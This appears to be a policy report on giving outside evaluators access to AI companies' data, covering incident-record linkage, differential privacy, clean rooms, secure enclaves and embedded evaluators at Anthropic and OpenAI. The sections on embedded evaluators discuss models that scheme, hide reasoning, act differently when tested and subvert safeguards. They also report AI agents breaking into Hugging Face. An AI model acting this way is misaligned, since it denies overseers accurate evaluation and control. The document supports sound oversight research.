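An AI scheme could borrow from both Korea and Australia. Korea's rule would stop companies from setting up their own linker to favor them, and its key manager would reduce how much data they had to hand over. Australia's questions about conflicts of interest would matter more than they do in health, because a technology group that sells AI products should not match its competitors' incident records.

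### How sure is the match?

Suppose company A's coding agent deletes a customer's files. The customer complains to company A and to the firm that supplies the agent's model. Each logs the incident, but the two records share no reference number. A linker has to decide whether they describe the same event.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, the linker estimates two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same event. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different events. Agreement on a field adds a match weight of log2(*m*/*u*), so each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. Here are some invented figures for three fields that agree:

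| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Error message | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 8.6 |
| Programming language | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| All three | | | 22,800 | 14.5 |

The error message gets the most weight because two unrelated incidents would rarely produce the same one. Its *m* is below 1 because a company might cut the message short when logging it.

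The linker has to weigh the ratio of 22,800 against how unlikely a match was to begin with. If the supplier has about 10,000 incidents on file and only one is company A's, the prior odds for any given record are about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by 22,800 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of about 70%. If the dates had differed, the weight for the date field would have been log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), or about −3.2, and the probability would have fallen to about 1%.

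Even 0.7 is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields agree independently, but an error message often reveals the programming language. If two records with the same message always have the same language, agreement on language adds no evidence. Without the language field, the ratio is 7,200 and the probability is about 0.42. Incident records are full of overlaps like this, so a linker that copied its method from health data could easily become overconfident.

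Fellegi and Sunter's method sets two thresholds. The linker accepts pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person to check. A pair with a 0.7 probability of being a match should go to a person. If the linker accepted 1,000 such pairs automatically, about 300 would be false links, which treat two separate events as one. If it rejected them all, it would miss about 700 true links and count each of those events twice. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

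Linkage errors also weaken the pattern a researcher is looking for. Suppose both model versions in the deleted-files example had equally many sessions and the linker assigned 20% of each to the wrong version. The fault rates of 12 and 1 in every 10,000 would appear to be 9.8 and 3.2, so a twelvefold difference would shrink to threefold. Missed links are harder to correct for because they may not be random. A company that often renamed its models would have more missed links, so its products could look safer.

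### What the records would need to have in common

No government wrote these rules for records about AI models, so the design below extrapolates from them. It would need four kinds of shared identifier.

The model's version number would have to change whenever the company altered the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters, since any of these changes could cause a fault. A digital fingerprint of the weights could help, but even a harmless change, such as compressing the model to run more cheaply, would produce a new fingerprint, so the register of versions would also have to record which version each one came from.

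If each record also listed the version of any outside software used, the researcher could test whether a software update, rather than the new model, caused the deleted files. They would look for sessions that combined the new model with the old software. If files were deleted just as often in those sessions, the update would be an unlikely cause.

Someone banned by one company for trying to build malware may open an account with another. To detect this, the companies could each use the same secret key to turn email addresses or payment details into codes that can be matched. Anyone with the key could encode a list of known addresses and look for matches, so it would be sensible for a separate key manager to hold it, as in Korea. Linking accounts is the part of the design closest to ordinary data linkage, because the records are about people.

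The first company to log an incident could give it a random reference number and pass that number to its suppliers. If the number agreed in 90% of pairs of records that describe the same incident, and in one in a million pairs that don't, a matching number alone would raise the odds of a true match in the example above to 90 to 1. This would take little effort, and companies could start before anyone set up a linker.

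With these in place, a linkage unit could receive the identifiers while the researcher received descriptions of what went wrong. But the separation would be weaker than in health research, because a cancer researcher has no use for patients' names, while an AI researcher's finding may be that a particular model version is faulty. The researcher could work with labels such as "version 1" and "version 2", but if one proved faulty, somebody would have to tell the companies which it was, which the linkage unit could do privately. The descriptions would also need editing, because a transcript may name the product, and companies would have to agree on who edited them.

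Agreement across borders would be harder still. Australia's state and federal linkage units work well within their own areas but struggle to link data between them because their systems weren't designed for it, according to the research network PHRN's *National Master Linkage Key*. AI companies sell the same model in dozens of countries. If each country appointed its own linker with its own identifiers, the same problem would recur on a larger scale, so it would be better for countries to agree on the identifiers first.

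### Too few companies to hide among

An AI company could object that this coding and separating will not conceal its identity, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas a cancer patient is one of thousands. If a file labels three of these companies X, Y and Z, a reader who knows when one of them released a new version can find the label whose records change that week, and after identifying two companies this way, can work out the third by elimination.

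Adding the companies' figures together doesn't solve this either. Suppose they had 900, 60 and 40 incidents, and the linker publishes only the total of 1,000. The company with 60 can subtract its own figure and learn that the other two had 940 between them. If it knows that one of them is much larger, it can estimate that company's figure at slightly under 940, close to the true figure of 900. With only two companies in the total, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

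The objection is correct about anonymity, and it weakens some precedents more than others. A Korean institution must make sure that combined data does not identify an individual, as Prighter's *Combination and Release of Pseudonymized Information Processed by Different Personal Information Controllers* explains. A linker could not keep a similar promise to AI companies. Far more businesses use AI models than build them, so a linker could safely publish a total for 500 businesses that use coding agents. But that total would still concern only a few underlying models.

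A linker can protect companies without making them anonymous. Australia's Act already works partly like this. It allows a project to use personal information without consent in some circumstances if an accredited provider controls access, and it relies on the provider's rules and the threat of prison to prevent misuse. A linker for AI data could likewise assume that the researcher will work out who company X is, then bind the researcher to secrecy and apply the usual controls of a trusted research environment. The researcher might publish the finding that a fault came from a shared component, without giving figures for any company.

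This protects a company less than anonymity would, because the company has to trust people to keep a secret. It would mainly fear that the records would be used against it. Australia's Act prohibits using data shared under it to detect offences or prepare court cases, among other enforcement purposes. A similar rule for AI would make companies more willing to supply incident records, but it would prevent a regulator from acting on evidence of lawbreaking that the linker found. The rule would also need an exception for imminent danger, and companies would be right to worry about how broadly officials might interpret that exception.

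## The case for software-enforced terms: data clean rooms and secure enclaves

Trusted research environments and linkage agencies rely on people keeping their word. Some technologists would rather have code and hardware enforce the terms of access, so that less depends on how well any institution behaves.

Proponents of software-enforced terms would use data clean rooms and secure enclaves. In a data clean room, two or more parties run only agreed queries on combined data, without seeing each other's records. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. If these worked perfectly, the three companies whose coding agents deleted customers' files could load their incident records, run matching code that all three had inspected, and take out only the finding, and no linkage unit would need to see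 the records.

### From upload to result

Clean rooms are mostly an advertising tool. Suppose a newspaper and a grocery store want to know whether a coffee advertisement in the paper increased sales. Each company uses a shared secret key to turn its customers' email addresses into codes, then uploads its records. The service can then match customers without showing either company the other's list. Amazon's clean room service offers such a key, according to *Data clean rooms*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

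The two companies then agree on query templates. One template might count the subscribers who bought coffee in a given week, and the analyst can change only the week. The service rejects any other request, such as one for a list of the buyers. It can also withhold results about groups below a minimum size, say 50 people, and add a small random error, or noise, to the results it releases.

A minimum group size works like the thresholds that output checkers use in a trusted research environment. Both can be defeated by subtracting one permitted count from another to work out the count for a group below the minimum. Adding noise to the counts is a better defence because it makes the difference between them inexact too.

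### How much noise is enough

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for deciding how much noise to add. A method meets the standard with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. One record can change a count by at most 1, so for counts it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked at zero) with a scale of 1/ε.

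The evaluator found 37 hazardous documents in a company's training data, and 36 after leaving out one publisher. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The service might release 35 for the first search and 38 for the second, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the publisher. Someone who thought there was an even chance that a particular document was in the data could be at most 62% sure of it after one such answer.

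The protection weakens with each query because the values of ε add up. Ten queries at 0.5 add up to 5, and in the worst case the same person could then be more than 99% sure. If all ten queries were identical, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of only 0.9. The software must therefore keep a running total of ε and stop answering when it reaches a set limit, called the privacy budget. Keeping the total for ten queries to 0.5 would require noise of scale 20 on each answer, far too much for a count of 37.

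For the biology question, noise has an advantage over a threshold of ten, which hides whether a filter missed nine documents or none. With noise at ε = 0.5, an evaluator choosing between those two cases would be right about 95% of the time.

But the noise in this calculation protects only one document. If a publisher might have supplied 20 of the 37, hiding its presence would take 20 times as much noise. The problem is worse for incident records. If one company accounts for 900 of 1,000 incidents, hiding its contribution at the same ε would take noise of scale 1,800, which would make the total useless. Noise can therefore protect a customer in an incident log, but not the anonymity of one of three AI companies.

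### A clean room is only as strict as its settings

In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that clean rooms do not by themselves protect privacy. The companies using them have to choose and configure each restriction, and many services give both sides full access to all the data by default. A clean room can help companies sell personal data, because a buyer can find the records that fill gaps in its customer profiles and pay only for those. It also adds another place where data can leak. The staff pointed out that an unlawful disclosure is still unlawful when it happens in a clean room.

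The warning had no legal force. It was a staff blog post with no commissioner's name on it, as AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* noted. But people in the business had made similar points. IAPP concluded that privacy in a clean room ultimately depends on the contracts between the partners. Ketch's *Clean room and privacy* (2024), a podcast from a company that sells privacy software, called it a well-worn criticism that putting data into a clean room does not give anyone permission to use it. It is also unclear who has to check for permission. The think tank FPF (2024) cites an advertising standards body that put the duty on whoever contributes the data, and an FTC complaint a year later that suggested recipients have duties too.

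The FTC was worried about shoppers, whose data both companies in a clean room want to exploit. An AI company and an evaluator have opposing interests, so each has a reason to check that the settings restrict the other. That is some reassurance, but not for users whose conversations appear in incident logs or publishers whose licensed text is in the training data. Like the shoppers, they depend on two parties that may not care enough to protect them.

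### Searching training data from outside

Clean rooms suit short, repetitive queries on tidy tables. An evaluator examining training data needs to write new code. Remote execution allows this because the code runs where the data is held, as in OpenSAFELY. The nonprofit OpenMined builds PySyft, an open-source tool for remote execution, and tried it on AI training data with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

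OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration in which EleutherAI played the AI company and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Security Institute had supplied a private set with a lot of material about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and the respiratory virus RSV, which were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms.

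The evaluator had to find out, without reading the data, whether it covered them. The evaluator used mock data with the same structure to write and test a search, then submitted the code. The search used a standard keyword method that ranks a document highly if it often uses a term that is rare elsewhere. The host reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results. EleutherAI then released a summary, but none of the documents.

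| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Returned documents that were relevant | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The evaluator learned that all three organisms were in the data, which was the purpose of the exercise. But the RSV query returned roughly 60 documents, of which about seven were relevant, and it missed four or five other relevant ones. An evaluator who used the search to estimate how much a filter had let through would count irrelevant documents and overlook relevant ones.

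These error rates were available only because the organisers already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know that for a real training set, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy on other data beforehand. It also suggests the company could release a few documents for the evaluator to read. Another possibility is to run a language model next to the data, have it read every document the search finds, and release only its count of the relevant ones. Somebody would still have to check the model's judgement against a human's.

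The evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI had run the code as written or on the data it had promised, a problem OpenMined left for future work. This lack of proof matters little between partners in a demonstration but a great deal when the host is the company under examination.

### Access under a court's supervision

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and American rules on disclosure before trial required OpenAI to let the newspaper's side search its training data for Times articles. OpenAI kept custody of the data and provided two virtual machines (simulated computers on its own systems) for the search. Lawyers and experts for the Times and the Daily News spent more than 150 hours searching in the first weeks of November 2024, according to a letter they sent to the court on 20 November.

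The letter said that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and original file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They had to redo a week's work. They said they had no reason to believe the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for the settings change that caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

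The dispute over access later moved to ChatGPT's records. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

This was much deeper access to training data than evaluators had obtained through voluntary requests. It also shows how much power a host has, even under court supervision. The judge could order OpenAI to repair the damage or pay for it, but the newspapers' results would have been safe only if there had been a copy that OpenAI's engineers could not reach.

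### Evaluators have secrets too

In the EleutherAI demonstration, the host could read the evaluator's search code. A real AI company with that access could tailor its data to pass the evaluation. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most work on outside access has focused on the company's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

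They define the problem with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. In the biology case, the evaluator needs information about documents that the company wants to hide, and the company wants to read the search code before it runs on the company's data, but the evaluator wants to hide that code.

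Tests of models raise the same problem. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary interface gives the company a copy, which can end up in training data even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Bucknall and colleagues note that, because of this risk, OpenAI's o3 model was not tested on the fully private questions in ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Some tests also contain dangerous material, such as cyberattack questions written with government experts.

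A contract can forbid a company to log the test questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that the company complies. Alternatively, a public body can keep the questions and run the test itself. NIST, the US standards agency, has a programme that tests models submitted by volunteers on unseen data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. This protects the test, but a company with a valuable model may not want to hand it over. Enclaves are meant to let the test run without exposing the questions to the company or the model to the evaluator.

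### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave's security begins with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected its own server's memory should therefore find only scrambled data.

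Encryption doesn't tell the evaluator what the enclave will do with the questions, since its software might simply email them to the company. Attestation deals with this. Trask and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

1. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes a hash of it (a digital fingerprint).
2. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, a random number from the user to show that the report is new, and a key for opening an encrypted connection to that particular enclave.
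3. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends data only if they all match.

The user can get the expected hashes by building the software from its public source code. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who builds it gets an identical file. One honest person can then expose a substitution by getting a different hash. But the lowest layers are the manufacturer's closed code, which users have to trust.

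The remaining problem is the code that each side wants to hide from the other. Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code is made up of publicly known steps. The code that runs a language model is largely standard mathematical operations from public libraries. The company can black out the parts that reveal its design, while software checks that those parts use only operations on an approved list. Since none of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave, the evaluator doesn't need to read the hidden parts.

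### From stand-ins to a commercial model

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of both sides' secrets. Both parties inspected mock versions, approved the code and checked the attestation. The enclave then received the model and data, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

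A test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that outsiders had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. One evaluator, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute brought questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's answers either.

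The technical report acknowledges several gaps. Rewriting the model's code to use only public components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders could not independently reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned the servers. AVERI was trying to keep its questions from Google but had to trust Google at several of the points where attestation is supposed to make trust unnecessary. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a test this way with real assets, but weaker evidence that the questions would have stayed secret if Google had wanted to read them.

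An enclave also has to run the right model. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a company could submit one version for testing and sell another. Attestation could help if the company also ran its public service in enclaves, because users could compare the hashes of the two versions. This is starting to look practical. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. Google Cloud hosts part of Apple's private AI service on similar technology (Google Cloud, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals can use enclaves to test medical AI on patients' records.

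The Google pilot used a small model on a single processor, but the largest models are harder to run in enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, judged current enclaves generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Spreading a model over many enclaves is possible in principle, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal how the model works.

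Checking the software also requires specialists. The security firm NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, and the review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. Few evaluators have the resources for this, so most would rely on someone else's review.

### Why it matters who owns the machine

In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the security of its enclaves. The latest of these attacks worked against current Intel and AMD products and also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI processors, according to SecurityWeek. Such an attacker may be able to read protected data or make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

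Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, kept to the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that protection from anyone with physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to provide.

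Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers on the network, and guards and locked doors deal with most of the physical risk. An evaluator may have to guard against the data centre's owner, because if an AI company runs the enclave in its own data centre, the people with the strongest motive to read the evaluator's questions can also open the server.

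Attestation does not normally reveal where a machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and Carle (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that a valid report is no evidence that the enclave is in a trusted data centre, and that an attacker can combine reports from different machines to pass one off as another. Their solution ties the enclave's report to a separate security chip in the same machine. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026), Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney draft a standard for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. An evaluator could use such a statement to refuse any server that the AI company owns.

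Knowing who owns a server doesn't make the owner trustworthy. An engineer's forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues that customers of all the big cloud companies still have to trust the operator, and that a government can compel an operator to help it and keep quiet. An evaluator with classified questions would therefore want to know which country the server was in.

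It is sensible to place the enclave with a host that is neither the company nor the evaluator, and to fit the servers with tamper-evident enclosures. The host would be a trusted intermediary, but it would do much less than a trusted research environment. It would mainly have to keep people away from the machines, and would not read anything, check results or match records. An outsider can inspect the host's physical security more easily than the discretion of a team of output checkers. Enclaves therefore reduce how much an institution has to be trusted with, but they don't remove the need for one.

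### Who may ask which question

In PySyft, code runs only after both parties approve it. An AI company that objects to the biology question can refuse the search, and the software will enforce that refusal as reliably as it would an approval. The Times got its search because the law obliged OpenAI to allow it. An evaluator without such a right can run tests securely in an enclave, but only the tests the company agrees to.

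Differential privacy makes it more important to choose which questions to allow, because a privacy budget is limited. If a training set has a total ε of 5 and each search uses 0.5, the budget allows ten searches. A biosecurity researcher, a copyright holder and a child-safety group might want six each. The software can count the searches, but somebody has to set the total and decide who gets them. A company that made both decisions could give most of the budget to evaluators it liked.

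Hiding the questions from the company also means the evaluator must be vetted before the enclave starts, which ordinary tests don't require. A company that can read the questions may notice if someone is using a test to extract instructions for a weapon. In a double-blind test it can't, and an evaluator working with a model stripped of its safety filters might receive usable answers that nobody else sees. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, treat enclaves and differential privacy as one layer of protection alongside contracts and physical security, and want national authorities to certify or accredit evaluators.

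## The case for placing evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sends code into an enclave or a clean room has to decide beforehand what to ask. Someone who works inside the company can read its documents, ask an engineer why the team abandoned a test, and then ask a better question. Some evaluators and company leaders therefore think the data should stay at the company and outsiders, called embedded evaluators, should work there under contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks.

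### What tests of a finished model can miss

Outside tests usually start when a model is nearly finished. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, thinks this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a finished model could scheme undetected only if it judged well when to misbehave, so that it did nothing blatant while people were watching, and if its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict how it would act in other situations.

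Suppose a half-trained model writes in its reasoning that it will behave well for now to avoid being changed. The developer notices and adds training examples with nicer-sounding reasoning, and the finished model never mentions such a plan. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the extra training removed the goal or just taught the model not to mention it. An evaluator with access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) could see the earlier reasoning and investigate.

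Apollo wants evaluators to examine the training data and the developer's decisions as well as the checkpoints. Each time something goes wrong in training, the developer fixes it and carries on. Each fix may be sensible, but a long series of them can amount to training the model to look safe. Evaluators could detect this only from a record of the fixes.

A January 2025 article in METR's *Updates* argues that models can be dangerous before release, so testing just before release is not enough. A company can put a new model to work on its own code and research while the public is still using the previous one. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine how each company used AI internally, instead of testing one model before its launch.

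Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model could behave well in an evaluation and differently afterwards, and argued that evaluators therefore need deeper access. Evaluators inside the company could look at what the model did in normal use.

Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to carry out these assessments. It also admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and nobody has yet had a real case to practise on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, since internal teams know their systems best. Apollo agrees that developers know more, but it thinks they have little commercial reason to look for a problem that customers can't see, and that outsiders have no reason to believe them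 if they report finding nothing.

Embedding also brings back a risk that trusted research environments were designed to reduce. Apollo points out that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves. But a training method might take only two sentences to explain, and an evaluator who has read them could repeat them from memory. The company then has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement, a kind of protection that Goldacre and Morley thought too weak for patients' records. Relying on such agreements is easier to defend for six people whom the company has vetted than for thousands of researchers, and Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets this way.

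### What the companies promised

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He called on every leading AI company to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that month.

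Both companies also made a weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge while showing its partner very little. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this plausible but noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise, which the agreements do not meet.

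| Evaluator and host | People and time | What they can reach | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Its own reports, which Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
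| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts | One report, on released models only, subject to redactions |
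| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team that studies models' internal workings | Model internals during training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Anthropic began giving METR's team this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company also supplied equipment and workspace. The team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

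OpenAI instead gave each evaluator a defined subject. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine one training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

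Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It accepts free use of companies' models, which it needs for its research. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

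Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who will read its secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling why it had rejected someone. By contrast, when British researchers apply to use public data, a panel reviews them, and the organisation they want to study does not run that panel.

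### From an observation to a published finding

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that her team ignored a warning during training. If the engineer is not on a list of approved staff, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Even if she is on the list, Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

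This rule has a reasonable purpose, since a lunchtime remark may be wrong. But it means that the company hears about the most sensitive leads early, and an engineer who knows this may say nothing. Staff can risk their jobs by sharing information, and OpenAI has been in a dispute over researchers it dismissed for allegedly sharing information with METR. A company can't protect its secrets if every employee decides what an outsider may know, and an evaluator approved for one project has no general right to the company's information. But employees often know about a problem before anyone else, and if they can lose their jobs for telling an evaluator, the evaluator will mostly hear what managers are happy to share. A protected channel for safety concerns, with written rules on what staff can disclose, would help both the company and its employees.

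Transluce will send its report to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see all of it, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

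OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was one of seven principles the company set out in September. Software companies routinely ask for the same thing when someone finds a security hole, because publishing early would help attackers. The argument is weaker if an evaluator finds that a company broke its own safety policy.

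The strangest restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will have access to at least one. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders can find dangers before a model is released. Yet the public, which has no other way to learn about these internal models, won't see what the pilot finds about them, although OpenAI's board committee will.

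All of these evaluators can disclose something about the limits on their work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers them essential to the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce will list what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and what difference that made. These rights can't recover the missing evidence, but they stop a company from quietly narrowing an investigation and then presenting the result as proof that nothing is wrong.

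Earlier arrangements gave companies more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could drop out of the four-company pilot without anyone being told.

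### METR's redacted assessment

The most important test so far of embedded evaluation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to conduct about 15 interviews and review internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of this work came before Anthropic announced the new access in October.

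METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Part of the evidence is public. METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores and found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

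But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

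Readers can reasonably infer that METR, which had unusual access and which Anthropic did not pay, thinks progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that Anthropic let it publish a conclusion many people would find alarming. They also know that the conclusion rests on more than the benchmark figures, which they might not have known if METR had lacked the right to disclose that there were redactions.

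Outsiders can't check whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached 1.5 from the same material. Outsiders can't see the patients' records in OpenSAFELY either, but they can read the code that produced the results. In METR's case, they can't see much of the evidence or fully follow the reasoning that depends on it.

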